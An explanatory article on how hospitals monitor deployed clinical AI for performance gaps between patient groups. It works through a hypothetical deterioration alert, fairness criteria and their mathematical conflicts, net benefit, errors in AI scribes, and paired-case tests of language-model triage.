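# Monitoring Deployed Clinical AI for Fairness Between Patient Groups

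## What monitoring a clinical AI system by patient group involves

Clinical AI systems are computer programs that estimate something about a patient, or write text about them, for hospital staff to use. Such a system may work better for some patients than for others. The most direct way for a hospital to find out is to compare the system's predictions with what later happened, separately for groups such as men and women or older and younger patients, and to repeat the comparison for as long as the system is in use. The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to learn what really happened to each patient and to decide what to make of a difference between groups.

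In 2025, 81% of American hospitals used AI of some kind, and 70% used it to predict how inpatients would fare, according to an analysis of a survey of 2,203 hospitals in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). Such prediction is called predictive AI, which ONC, the US federal office for health information technology, defines as the use of statistics and machine learning to classify people or give them a risk score. An alert is a message the software sends to a nurse or doctor when a patient's risk score is high enough.

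The most common use of AI, at 73% of hospitals, was drafting the clinical note from a recording of the visit. Image readers, which 55% of hospitals used, mark suspected abnormalities on X-rays and CT scans or move urgent cases up the queue. Radiology accounted for about 76% of the AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2025, according to *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

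Tools that write text are harder to monitor than scores, alerts and image readers, whose output comes down to a yes or no for each patient, as the standard performance measures assume. To compute an error rate for draft notes, someone first has to decide what counts as an error, such as a missing medication or an invented symptom, and then check the notes for it.

### From a prediction to a flag

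The Deterioration Index is a risk score from Epic, the leading US vendor of electronic health records, and hundreds of hospitals have adopted it since 2017. Every 15 minutes, it uses the data in a patient's record to calculate a score between 0 and 100. Higher scores mean the patient is more likely to die or need urgent escalation of care in the hours ahead. The hospital has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the system flags a patient, and decide how staff should respond to a flag.

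The choice of threshold strongly affects how often a model misses deterioration and how often its flags are wrong. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) studied the index at eight Midwestern hospitals where it ran without clinicians seeing its scores. At a threshold of 37.4, half of the scores from the 12 hours before a deterioration were high enough to raise a flag, but only 2.1% of flags, or about one in 48, were followed by deterioration within 12 hours. With the same model and patients, a threshold of 68.3 raised that proportion to one in ten, but the index missed 92% of the scores it should have flagged.

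### The basic measures

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition or event whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition or event. Even when sensitivity and specificity are high, most flags can be wrong. If few patients deteriorate, a modest rate of false alarms among the many who don't can produce more flags than there are true cases.

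Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and observed frequency, assessed on the score itself before anyone applies a threshold. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients it gives a 20% risk will go on to have the event. Byrd and colleagues found that the Deterioration Index consistently overestimated risk. A score that does this can still rank patients sensibly, with those scoring 60 at higher risk than those scoring 30. Poor calibration therefore matters less for an alert whose threshold the hospital has tuned on its own patients than for a doctor who reads the score as a probability.

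To calculate each of these measures, the hospital needs a label, which is the recorded outcome it checks a prediction against. The gap is the difference in one measure between two patient groups.

### The example hospital

A hypothetical hospital has 20,000 admissions a year and uses an alert for deterioration. For simplicity, each admission counts as one patient, whom the alert either flags or does not. Group A has 18,000 patients, of whom 5% deteriorate, and group B has 2,000, of whom 8% deteriorate. The alert catches 80% of the deteriorations in group A and 65% of those in group B, and its specificity is 90% in both.

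| | Group A | Group B | Whole hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 18,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Patients who deteriorate | 900 | 160 | 1,060 |
| – flagged | 720 | 104 | 824 |
| – missed | 180 | 56 | 236 |
| Patients who do not deteriorate | 17,100 | 1,840 | 18,940 |
| – flagged (false alarms) | 1,710 | 184 | 1,894 |
| – left unflagged | 15,390 | 1,656 | 17,046 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 65% | 78% |
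| Specificity | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 36% | 30% |

The right-hand column shows what a hospital sees if it does not split its figures by patient group. The overall sensitivity of 78% looks fine. It is close to group A's 80% because 900 of the 1,060 deteriorations (85%) happen in group A. The alert could perform much worse for group B without much effect on the total. If it worked as well for group B as for group A, it would catch 24 more patients a year, but overall sensitivity would rise by only two points. Group B currently makes up a tenth of admissions and almost a quarter of the missed deteriorations.

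The bottom row shows the opposite pattern. A flag in group B is more likely to be right than a flag in group A because deterioration is more common in group B. A committee that looked only at how often flags are right would conclude that the alert serves group B better.

The example's numbers are plausible. In the example, 5.3% of patients deteriorate. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study of 362,926 inpatient stays, 4.6% of patients moved from a ward to intensive care or died on a ward. The example alert's sensitivity in group B is 0.81 times its sensitivity in group A. For the Deterioration Index, Byrd and colleagues found a ratio of 0.64 for American Indian or Alaska Native patients compared with White patients, though that figure rests on 33 deteriorations and they call their subgroup results exploratory. The ratio for Black patients compared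 with White patients was 1.21, so the index detected a larger share of deteriorations among Black patients.

In one respect the table is unrealistic. It takes for granted a complete and correct record of who deteriorated, which no real hospital has.

### One audit or repeated measurement

All of these figures could come from a one-time audit. Before launch, the hospital runs the model on last year's admissions, fills in the table and decides whether to go ahead. This is worth doing because there is no easier time to discover that a model never worked for group B. But the result describes only last year's patients and habits of care. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) examined ten years of surgical predictions and found that some gaps between groups widened while others narrowed. They concluded that one-time assessments during development cannot assure fairness.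 They use the term fairness drift for a change in a gap over time while the system is in use.

Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, describe a model as "locked" when its formula stays as it was at approval, so the same inputs keep producing the same score. A locked model can still get worse because the hospital around it changes. The outcome may become more or less common. The inputs may shift, because patients arrive older and sicker or because a ward has bought monitors that read slightly differently. The relationship between the inputs and the outcome may also change. For example, if doctors adopt new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, a patient's medication history no longer predicts what it did in the training data.

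The early months of the coronavirus pandemic greatly changed who came to hospital and with what symptoms. Davis and colleagues describe a model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, that was temporarily taken out of use after its alerts rose by 43%. Most drift is harder to notice than a jump like that, and it may not affect every group. Suppose that in its second year the example alert catches 18 more deteriorations in group A and 18 fewer in group B, with admissions unchanged. Sensitivity rises to 82% in group A and falls to 54% in group B, but the whole-hospital figure is still 824 out of 1,060.

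A hospital generally begins by deciding which errors matter for the system and which patient groups to compare. It arranges to learn patients' outcomes, including those of patients the system did not flag. At set intervals it measures the errors in each group, allowing for chance, and compares each gap between groups with its value at launch. When a gap passes a limit set in advance, somebody investigates whether the cause lies in the model, the records, a change of patients or the way staff use the alert. Somebody with the authority to act then moves the threshold, orders a new version of the model, changes how staff respond to flags, switches the system off or, if there are good reasons, leaves it alone. Monitoring then continues, from a new baseline if the system has changed.

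Much of this should be written down before launch. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception*, a 2026 viewpoint article, calls for a written plan that names the baseline performance, the data feeds, the limits that trigger an alarm, the people responsible and the criteria for withdrawing the system. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, by Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), describes similar plans at Stanford Health Care, which specify which metrics to measure, when to review them, who must act when a metric changes and what that person should do. Planning the response seems to matter at least as much as planning the measurement, because a hospital can compute group B's 65% every quarter for years without anyone being responsible for investigating it.

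Monitoring tends to lag behind deployment. *State of the AI*, a 2026 article on radiology algorithms, describes a team that began building and deploying its own tools in 2019 and started monitoring them in earnest in spring 2024, with a separate plan for each algorithm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes existing monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive.

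### Where the idea came from

One term for this work is algorithmic stewardship. In 2020 Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte published *The case for algorithmic stewardship for artificial intelligence and machine learning technologies* in JAMA. Obermeyer had earlier led a study of a risk score that used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. *Algor-ethics*, a 2024 article on critical care, describes algorithmic stewardship as the judicious management of AI tools, within a framework that addresses bias and makes sure clinicians are ready to use them.

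The other term is "algorithmovigilance", which Peter Embí coined while he was president of the Regenstrief Institute, a health research organisation in Indianapolis. By his own account, in Healthcare Innovation's *Does healthcare need an algorithmovigilance movement*, the idea came from a discussion of how to deal with the unintended consequences of machine learning. He said medicine would need "something akin to pharmacovigilance", the surveillance of drugs for harmful effects. He published a commentary in JAMA Network Open in 2021. The Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) gives his definition as the scientific methods and activities for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare. The idea included differences between patient groups from the start, since Embí was responding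 to a study by IBM scientists of ways to remove bias from algorithms that predict postpartum depression.

The case for monitoring drugs after approval applies fairly well to clinical algorithms. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) points out that trials before approval generally have no more than 3,000 participants and tend to leave out the very old, the very young and people with several illnesses. Rare harms, and harms confined to one kind of patient, may therefore come to light only once a drug is on sale. A pre-launch audit of an algorithm has the same weakness. Algorithms are also harder to monitor than drugs because, as Embí noted, their effects depend on how a hospital deploys them, who uses them and at what point in the day's work.

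Balendran and colleagues propose adapting drug-safety practices to clinical AI. Both patients and professionals can report suspected drug reactions, and the researchers want both to be able to report AI errors too, because automatic logs record little about the clinical setting in which an error occurred. To test whether a drug caused a reaction, doctors may stop it and see whether the reaction goes away. The counterpart for software is to reproduce the error and then examine the components, from the scanner to the training data, to find the faulty one. In Europe, the official summary for an authorised drug breaks down its adverse effects by type of patient, such as children or people with kidney disease. Balendran and colleagues propose a similar document for every AI system in healthcare, giving its performance and risks for each patient subgroup or stating that no reliable information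 about that subgroup exists.

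## Choosing which errors to count

In the example hospital, the alert has lower sensitivity for group B (65% against 80%) but a higher positive predictive value (36% against 30%), so the group it seems to disadvantage depends on the measure used. A hospital therefore has to decide which errors matter before it starts monitoring gaps. That decision depends mostly on what staff do with the output.

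### Five criteria

Researchers formally define what it means for a system to work equally well for two groups in several ways. In the formulas below, the bar means "among", so P(flag | event, A) is the probability of a flag among patients in group A who have the event. The false alarm rate (1 minus specificity) is the share of patients without the event whom the system flags.

Equal opportunity means equal sensitivity:

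P(flag | event, A) = P(flag | event, B)

The harm here is a missed case. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the criterion for decisions such as lending, where people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. On a ward, the scarce resource is a nurse at the bedside, and patients who are about to deteriorate should have the same chance of getting one. The example alert fails this criterion by 15 points.

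Equalised odds, from the same paper, adds a second condition, an equal false alarm rate:

P(flag | no event, A) = P(flag | no event, B)

False alarms also do harm because they can lead to needless blood tests or antibiotics, and a group with a higher false alarm rate bears more of that harm. The example alert has a false alarm rate of 10% in both groups, so it meets the second condition but fails the first.

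Predictive parity means equal positive predictive value:

P(event | flag, A) = P(event | flag, B)

A flag can be more likely to be correct in one group of patients than in the other. If nurses find that flags for one group are usually wrong, they may start responding slowly to all of that group's flags, including the correct ones.

Calibration within groups means that predicted risk matches observed frequency in each group separately. For every score s:

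P(event | score = s, A) = P(event | score = s, B) = s

If a score is not calibrated within each group, a predicted risk of 20% can correspond to different actual risks in groups A and B, and a doctor who takes the number at face value will undertreat patients in one group or overtreat those in the other. Some versions of the criterion require only that patients with the same score have the same actual risk in both groups, without requiring that risk to equal the score, so a score that overstates everybody's risk by the same amount still passes. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because the flagged patients in one group may lie further above the threshold than those in the other.

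Demographic parity means that the system flags the same share of each group:

P(flag | A) = P(flag | B)

The harm in this case is that the groups get unequal shares of whatever results from a flag. Hardt and colleagues describe two faults in requiring equal flag rates. A hospital could meet the requirement by flagging the right patients in one group and random patients in the other, as long as the percentages matched. A perfect alert would fail the requirement, because it would flag 5% of group A and 8% of group B.

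| Criterion | What has to be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Sensitivity | 80% | 65% |
| Equalised odds | Sensitivity and false alarm rate | 80% and 10% | 65% and 10% |
| Predictive parity | Positive predictive value | 30% | 36% |
| Demographic parity | Share of patients flagged | 13.5% | 14.4% |

The example alert comes close to demographic parity while missing more than a third of group B's deteriorations. (Calibration is absent from the table because it depends on the individual scores, which the example leaves out.)

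One advantage of demographic parity is that it requires no record of who had the event, so it remains usable when that record is suspect. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a risk score that used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so their costs understated their needs. Checking the score against cost could not have revealed this, but comparing how the score treated each group, without reference to cost, might have.

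### Why the criteria conflict

Closing one gap between groups can widen another. Suppose a new version of the alert catches 80% of group B's deteriorations and keeps the false alarm rate at 10%. In group B, it would flag 128 patients correctly and 184 wrongly, so 41% of its flags would be correct. This would close the gap in sensitivity but widen the gap in positive predictive value from 6.5 to 11.4 percentage points.

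Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the connection in one equation. Let p be the share of a group that has the event, TPR the sensitivity (or "true positive rate"), FPR the false alarm rate and PPV the positive predictive value. A group of N patients then produces

true flags = N × p × TPR

false flags = N × (1 − p) × FPR

Dividing the second line by the first gives the number of false flags for each true one, (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR). The positive predictive value gives the same ratio by another route. If 30% of flags are right, there are 70 false flags for every 30 true ones, and in general the ratio is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the false alarm rate gives

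FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Any three of these quantities determine the fourth. If p differs between two groups, the other three cannot all be the same in both, unless the alert never raises a false alarm or never catches a case.

In group B, p is 8%. To match group A's sensitivity of 80% and its positive predictive value (29.6% before rounding), the alert would need a false alarm rate of 0.087 × 2.375 × 0.80, or about 17%. False alarms in group B would rise from 184 to 304 a year. The extra 120 would help nobody and would only make flags in group B as unreliable as flags in group A. The table shows what happens when group B matches group A on each possible pair of measures.

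| | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Group B now | 65% | 10% | 36% |
| Group B, matching sensitivity and false alarms | 80% | 10% | 41% |
| Group B, matching sensitivity and predictive value | 80% | 17% | 30% |
| Group B, matching false alarms and predictive value | 48% | 10% | 30% |

The equation allows the alert to reach 80% in group B at the same false alarm rate, as in the third row, so it doesn't justify the current 65%. Whether a real model could reach 80% depends on how clearly the available data show deterioration in group B.

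Chouldechova's result came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score with equal predictive values was bound to have unequal error rates.

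Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. Except in two special cases, no score can meet all three of these conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, the average score of patients who have the event is the same in both groups, and the average score of patients who don't have the event is the same in both groups.

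A short calculation shows why. In a calibrated group the average score equals p, since the predicted risks add up to the number of events. Write x for the average score of patients without the event and y for the average score of patients with it. Then

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, which rearranges to x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left-hand side is too, so p must also be the same. In the example hospital, the right-hand side is 0.053 for group A and 0.087 for group B, so no score can have the same x and y in both groups.

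One exception is equal base rates, where the event is equally common in both groups. A hospital could then satisfy all three conditions by giving every patient the same score, though more informative scores may also do so. The other exception is perfect prediction, where y is 1, x is 0 and the rearranged equation no longer applies. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if one of the exceptions nearly holds. The proof makes no assumption about where the score comes from, so it also applies to a doctor's estimates.

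Groups of patients rarely have identical rates of disease, and no clinical model is perfect, so a hospital that reports every fairness criterion will find that some of them fail. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) add in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even a model making the best possible use of its data will generally have unequal error rates, because the distribution of risk differs between groups.

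Merging the criteria into a single index doesn't help much. A common index for equalised odds reports the larger of two gaps, the one in sensitivity and the one in false alarm rates. The index is 15 points for the example alert. It would also be 15 points for an alert with equal sensitivity and a 15-point gap in false alarm rates, although that alert would harm patients in a different way. Matos and colleagues, who reviewed 63 fairness metrics from 42 publications, rate equalised odds "inadvisable" for this sort of reason and prefer to see the two rates side by side.

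They also warn against pursuing equality for its own sake. The example hospital could achieve equal opportunity by lowering the alert's sensitivity in group A to 65%, the same as in group B. The alert would then miss another 135 deteriorations a year in group A without catching any more in group B. A minimum sensitivity that every group must reach avoids this and is probably the better target for most hospitals.

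### Weighing misses against false alarms

Net benefit combines the two kinds of error in one number, weighted by how much harm each does. The weight comes from the threshold. As *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains, choosing a threshold amounts to saying how many false alarms are acceptable for each true case. A hospital that wants staff to respond at a risk of 10% is accepting nine false alarms for each deterioration caught, so it counts a false alarm as a ninth as bad as a miss. For a threshold t:

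net benefit = true flags/N − false flags/N × t/(1 − t)

Suppose the example hospital accepts nine false flags for each true one. Group A has 40 true flags and 95 false ones per 1,000 patients, for a net benefit of 40 − 95/9, or about 29 per 1,000. Group B has 52 true flags and 92 false ones, for a net benefit of about 42 per 1,000. This means the alert does as much good in group B as catching 42 deteriorations per 1,000 patients with no false alarms.

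Group B has the higher net benefit, even though the alert misses a larger share of its deteriorations, because more patients in group B deteriorate. The highest net benefit any alert could have is 50 per 1,000 in group A and 80 in group B. Net benefit is good for comparing two versions of an alert in the same group (raising group B's sensitivity to 80% would increase its net benefit from 42 to 54), but the raw figures are a poor way to compare groups.

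Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, adapted the measure for that purpose by putting each group's burden of illness back in:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the share of harm that treatment prevents in a correctly flagged patient. A group in which nobody has the event scores 1, and a group in which everybody has it and nobody gets treatment scores 0. If λ is one half in the example hospital, the alert raises group A from 950 to 965 per 1,000 and group B from 920 to 941. This narrows the health gap between the groups from 30 to 24, even though the alert is less sensitive for group B. If it worked as well for group B as for group A, the gap would shrink to 18.

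Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts the five-year risk of type 2 diabetes, using records of 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a British research cohort. Without a prevention programme, white people scored 9,801 per 10,000 and Asian people 9,380. With a model that took ethnicity into account, the scores were 9,808 and 9,435, so the gap narrowed by 48. A version that left out ethnicity underestimated Asian people's risk, and their score was 32 lower than with the model that included it.

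Matos and colleagues found no other measure of clinical usefulness among the 63 metrics. They recommend this one where there is a clear clinical rationale, and say it needs more testing. Its main weakness is that somebody has to choose the weights. The nine-to-one ratio and the value of λ are medical judgements, and a committee can get a different answer by changing them.

Net benefit calculated for the whole hospital can also mislead when one group gains more from treatment than another. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two equal groups in which half the people are ill. Treatment raises an ill person's quality of life from 34 to 94 in the first group but only to 79 in the second, and the model catches 90% of cases in the first group and 98% in the second. Overall net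 benefit is higher with the model (0.469) than if everybody is treated (0.467), but average quality of life is lower (91.49 compared with 91.50). This happens because the model misses more cases in the group that gains more from treatment, while net benefit gives every caught case the same value. The margin is tiny because the researchers built the example near the point where the better option changes, but a larger difference in what treatment achieves would make the error larger.

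### Matching the measure to the decision

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) choose the measure based on who reads the score, what they do next and the consequences of each kind of error. They work through three uses and choose different measures for them.

Sepsis alerts go to nurses and doctors who can order tests and start antibiotics at once. Roy and colleagues cite research on septic shock in which survival fell by about 7.6% for each hour that effective treatment was delayed after the onset of low blood pressure. A false alarm leads to blood draws and some unnecessary antibiotics, and makes staff a little less willing to respond next time. Roy and colleagues chose to measure the missed-case rate, which is 1 minus sensitivity, at a fixed alarm rate.

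The last condition matters because an alert can catch more cases just by flagging more patients. An alert that flags everybody has 100% sensitivity in every group but is useless. Staff at the example hospital answer 2,718 flags a year, about seven a day. To compare two versions of the alert fairly, the hospital should set both to produce that many flags, then count the deteriorations each one misses in group A and in group B.

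Readmission programmes offer extra support, such as home nursing visits or an early appointment, to patients likely to return to hospital within 30 days. Roy and colleagues again treat missed cases as the more important error. A patient who is missed goes home without help, and the patients most at risk of this often lack transport, stable housing or good insurance, so lower sensitivity in their group adds to their existing disadvantage. Roy and colleagues regard a false positive as a waste of resources. That understates the harm when places are limited, because giving a place to a low-risk patient means another patient goes without. If a programme has 500 places, the useful figure is how many of each group's future readmissions are among the 500 patients selected.

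When places are limited, a programme must also choose between the total benefit and the benefit to the worst-off group. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined this choice using a lung cancer model, with scans capped at 3% of people. They compared the best available ways of dividing the scans between the most deprived fifth of people and everyone else. Overall net benefit varied by only 0.8 per 10,000 people across these options, while net benefit for the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. In this case, favouring the most deprived people reduced the total benefit only slightly.

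Mortality scores in intensive care are different because doctors read the number itself, and it can influence who gets a bed and when to talk to a family about the aims of treatment. Suppose the score gives 100 patients in each group a 40% risk of death, and 40 die in group A but only 25 in group B. The score may still rank patients correctly within each group, and doctors may not be applying any threshold, but families in group B would be having these conversations based on a figure that is far too high. Roy and colleagues therefore choose calibration.

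An average calibration error can hide large errors in parts of the risk scale. Using simulated patients, Roy and colleagues divided the scale into ten bands for each group and compared predicted with observed risk in each band. The average error was about 7 percentage points, but the error in the worst band averaged 34. Some of that difference must be chance, since the worst band often has few patients. Still, a hospital should look at the bands where doctors make decisions. Matos and colleagues advise drawing a calibration plot for each group instead of relying on a summary figure.

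A single score can have more than one use. If nurses respond to the example alert while doctors read the underlying score as a probability, the hospital needs to monitor sensitivity for the first use and calibration for the second. It can report the other measures too, but it has to decide in advance which gap between groups will prompt someone to act, because with several measures, one will nearly always look reassuring.

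### Tools that write or converse

Some text tools give an answer that a hospital can score in the usual way. For example, a program that offers triage advice assigns each patient a level of urgency, and the hospital can count how many patients who turned out to need urgent care were told to wait. An AI scribe, which listens to a visit and drafts the clinical note, gives no such answer, so reviewers have to compare a sample of notes with recordings of the visits.

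Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, describe three kinds of error. The scribe may invent something (such as an examination that never took place), omit a symptom the patient mentioned, or misinterpret a remark and record the wrong treatment plan. Published rates of invention are around 1 to 3%, but they are hard to compare because some studies count only factual inaccuracies and others include omissions and inconsistencies.

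Two rates for a scribe correspond fairly closely to the measures for alerts. The share of important facts from the visit that reach the note resembles sensitivity, and the share of statements in the note that the recording supports resembles positive predictive value. Specificity has no real counterpart, because nobody can count everything that went unsaid and that the scribe rightly left out. A hospital can calculate the two rates for each patient group if reviewers use the same list of what counts as an important fact.

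Monitoring should record how serious errors are as well as how many occur. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a 2026 study of simulated medication histories, compared an AI scribe with a human one on 2,160 items. The AI got 46 (2%) wrong, recording 36 incorrectly and omitting 10. Nine of the errors were wrong dates of birth. Another changed a prawn allergy to no known allergies, which could do much more harm than a wrong date of birth but counts the same in the total. Omissions are easier to overlook than incorrect entries, because a clinician checking the draft sees only what is there. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a 2025 comparison of six products for primary care, found omissions in all six.

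For AI scribes, a gap between patient groups can begin with speech recognition. Word error rate, the usual measure, is the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* (2026) cites a finding by Koenecke and colleagues that error rates were twice as high for Black speakers. That finding is several years old and concerns speech recognition in general, so the gap in today's scribes could be quite different. Word error rate also counts every error equally, so mishearing "um" counts as much as mishearing "no". According to the 2026 review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, the mistakes that affect care tend to involve drug names, measurements, negations, and left and right. A hospital would do better to count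 these mistakes separately, broken down by accent and language.

Interpreters add another source of error. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) wrote five scripts for visits in Spanish and English and planted 20 interpreting mistakes in them, ten in interpreting the patient and ten in interpreting the clinician. Three Spanish-speaking medical students acted the parts, and the researchers played the recordings to two commercial scribes. One scribe reproduced 11 of the mistakes in its notes, eight in interpreting the patient and three in interpreting the clinician. The other reproduced 12, including all ten in interpreting the patient.

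In one script, the patient said that he did not hear well and sometimes had ringing in one ear. The interpreter passed on only the ringing, and one of the notes then recorded "no other hearing problems". In another, the interpreter left out a yellow crust on a child's rash, but one scribe included it in the note, presumably from the Spanish, so these tools can sometimes correct an interpreter. The percentages are only a rough guide because the study used 20 scripted mistakes and software from August 2025. The study is more useful for showing that notes have to be compared with what the patient said, because a reviewer who checked them against the interpreter's English would have marked most of these errors as correct.

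Few hospitals have such evidence. *Beyond Time Saved*, a 2026 framework for evaluating scribes, notes that most published evaluations cover English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. In Singapore, by contrast, patients commonly switch between English and Mandarin, Malay or Tamil, and relatives often join in.

When AI drafts replies to patients' messages, reviewers can count the drafts that miss an urgent symptom or give wrong instructions. They should check both the unedited draft and the message sent. If they check only the sent messages, they may miss a gap in draft quality between patient groups, because clinicians are spending extra time correcting the replies to one group.

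### Paired cases

Another method does not require knowing the correct answer. The tester takes one case, makes copies that differ only in a word such as "Black" or "White", and compares the outputs. Any systematic difference must come from that word. This method compares versions of one patient, whereas the measures above compare groups. Research on correcting bias rarely uses it. *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*, a 2026 review, found that all 35 of its studies used group measures and none measured fairness between individuals.

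In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) applied the method to teams of language models. They wrote five versions of each of 120 real emergency cases, four naming the patient's race and one leaving it out. Five copies of a model read the case and answered separately, then discussed it for two rounds, and a final step merged their answers into one decision. The main outcome was the level on the Emergency Severity Index, a triage scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They tested five models, each with four arrangements of who could read whose answers, which made 20 kinds of team.

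Before any discussion, switching between the Black and White versions changed the triage level in 6% to 11% of comparisons, depending on the model. The models' output is partly random, so some changes would occur even between identical texts. Random changes should favour each version about equally, but the Black version got the more urgent level in 99 of the 110 changes with Llama and 80 of the 105 with Qwen3.

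Discussion did not remove the difference. All 20 kinds of team gave the Black versions more urgent triage on average, by 0.02 to 0.07 of a level. These small gaps all come from the same 120 cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be. Even so, each kind of team ran three times, and the average gap did not favour the White versions in any of the 60 runs.

A comparison of accuracy would probably have missed this. In the 60 cases with a recorded triage level, the average error differed between the Black and White versions by no more than 0.044 of a level in any team. The models tended to underestimate urgency, so rating Black patients as more urgent made their triage slightly more accurate, if anything. Wang and colleagues call the pattern "disparity laundering" because each decision looks reasonable by itself, and the inequality appears only when someone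 compares the two versions. They consider it a harm, even though it favours a group that often gets worse care, because it makes urgency depend on a label and emergency departments have limited capacity.

Telling the final step to be fair, or deleting words about race from what it read, changed the gap by at most about 0.02 of a level, because the difference was already in the triage levels that the individual models had passed on. Asking each model to correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 teams. Withholding race from every model worked, since it makes the versions identical, and accuracy stayed about the same. Giving each member of the team a different version of the patient also worked, as long as all the members could read one another's answers. The gap between members who saw a Black patient and members who saw a White one then fell by 67% to 94%. These results give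 hospitals a reason to run paired cases through the whole system as staff use it, because testing one component may not show how the whole system behaves.

Paired tests miss a lot because they change only one word, while real groups also differ in how they describe symptoms, how complete their records are and which illnesses they have. A tool that underestimates urgency for anyone with a thin medical history would pass every paired test but still serve groups who have seen fewer doctors less well. Deleting the word has the same limitation. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang in which bias remained after the removal of details that indirectly reveal a patient's group.

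A tool can also give the same wrong answer for both versions of a patient. If it sends both home with a heart attack, the pair shows no gap. In some cases the answers should differ. Abdominal pain, for example, has different possible causes in men and women. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the sexes only on 118 cases in which sex should make no difference, so they did not test cases in which it should.

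For AI scribes, a hospital can make paired recordings by having people with different accents read the same script. This isolates the effect of accent, but real patients also differ in the words they use.

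## Choosing the patient groups and having enough patients in them

In the example hospital, every patient belongs to group A or group B, and the hospital knows which. A real hospital has to decide which groups to compare, find out who belongs to them, and check that each has enough patients to detect a gap. The number of patients is usually the tightest constraint. Even a full year of data from the example hospital can only place the 15-point gap in sensitivity between 7 and 23 points.

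### Which groups to compare

Most researchers start with traits that discrimination law protects. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI and found that 90% compared demographic groups, most often by sex (67%), race or ethnicity (64%) and age (36%). Only 19% used socioeconomic traits such as income or insurance, and 14% used clinical ones. None of the studies looked at disability, which many laws protect, or at patients with limited English.

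Known health inequities can give a more specific reason to compare groups. Many deterioration alerts use blood oxygen readings from a finger sensor, and Roy and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which such sensors missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in White patients. A hospital with such an alert should compare its errors by race, whether or not the law requires it.

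Other groups matter only for a particular tool. Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three AI tools at Stanford Health Care and identified 11 groups that might fare worse. One tool predicts when a patient's next blood test will show no change, so that doctors can skip it. A clinician worried about patients restarting blood thinners after a bleed, because their results may look stable while they still need several days of testing. Another tool screens electrocardiograms for a rare thickening of the heart muscle. One of its developers pointed out that a tracing typical of the disease can be normal in a young Black athlete. Interviewees discussing the third tool, which deals with readmission, named patients with limited English, who may not understand their discharge instructions.

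These are mostly suspicions from one health system, and somebody still has to measure whether the tools do worse for these patients. But there is evidence that demographic comparisons alone can miss failures. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of an FDA-cleared breast screening system that performed evenly across race, ethnicity and age groups but did worse on certain kinds of image and tumour.

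Each added group increases the chance of a false finding, and hospitals often lack reliable records of characteristics such as housing or preferred language. A short list of groups, fixed before launch with a reason given for each, seems better than comparing patients on every variable in the database.

### Searching the data for groups

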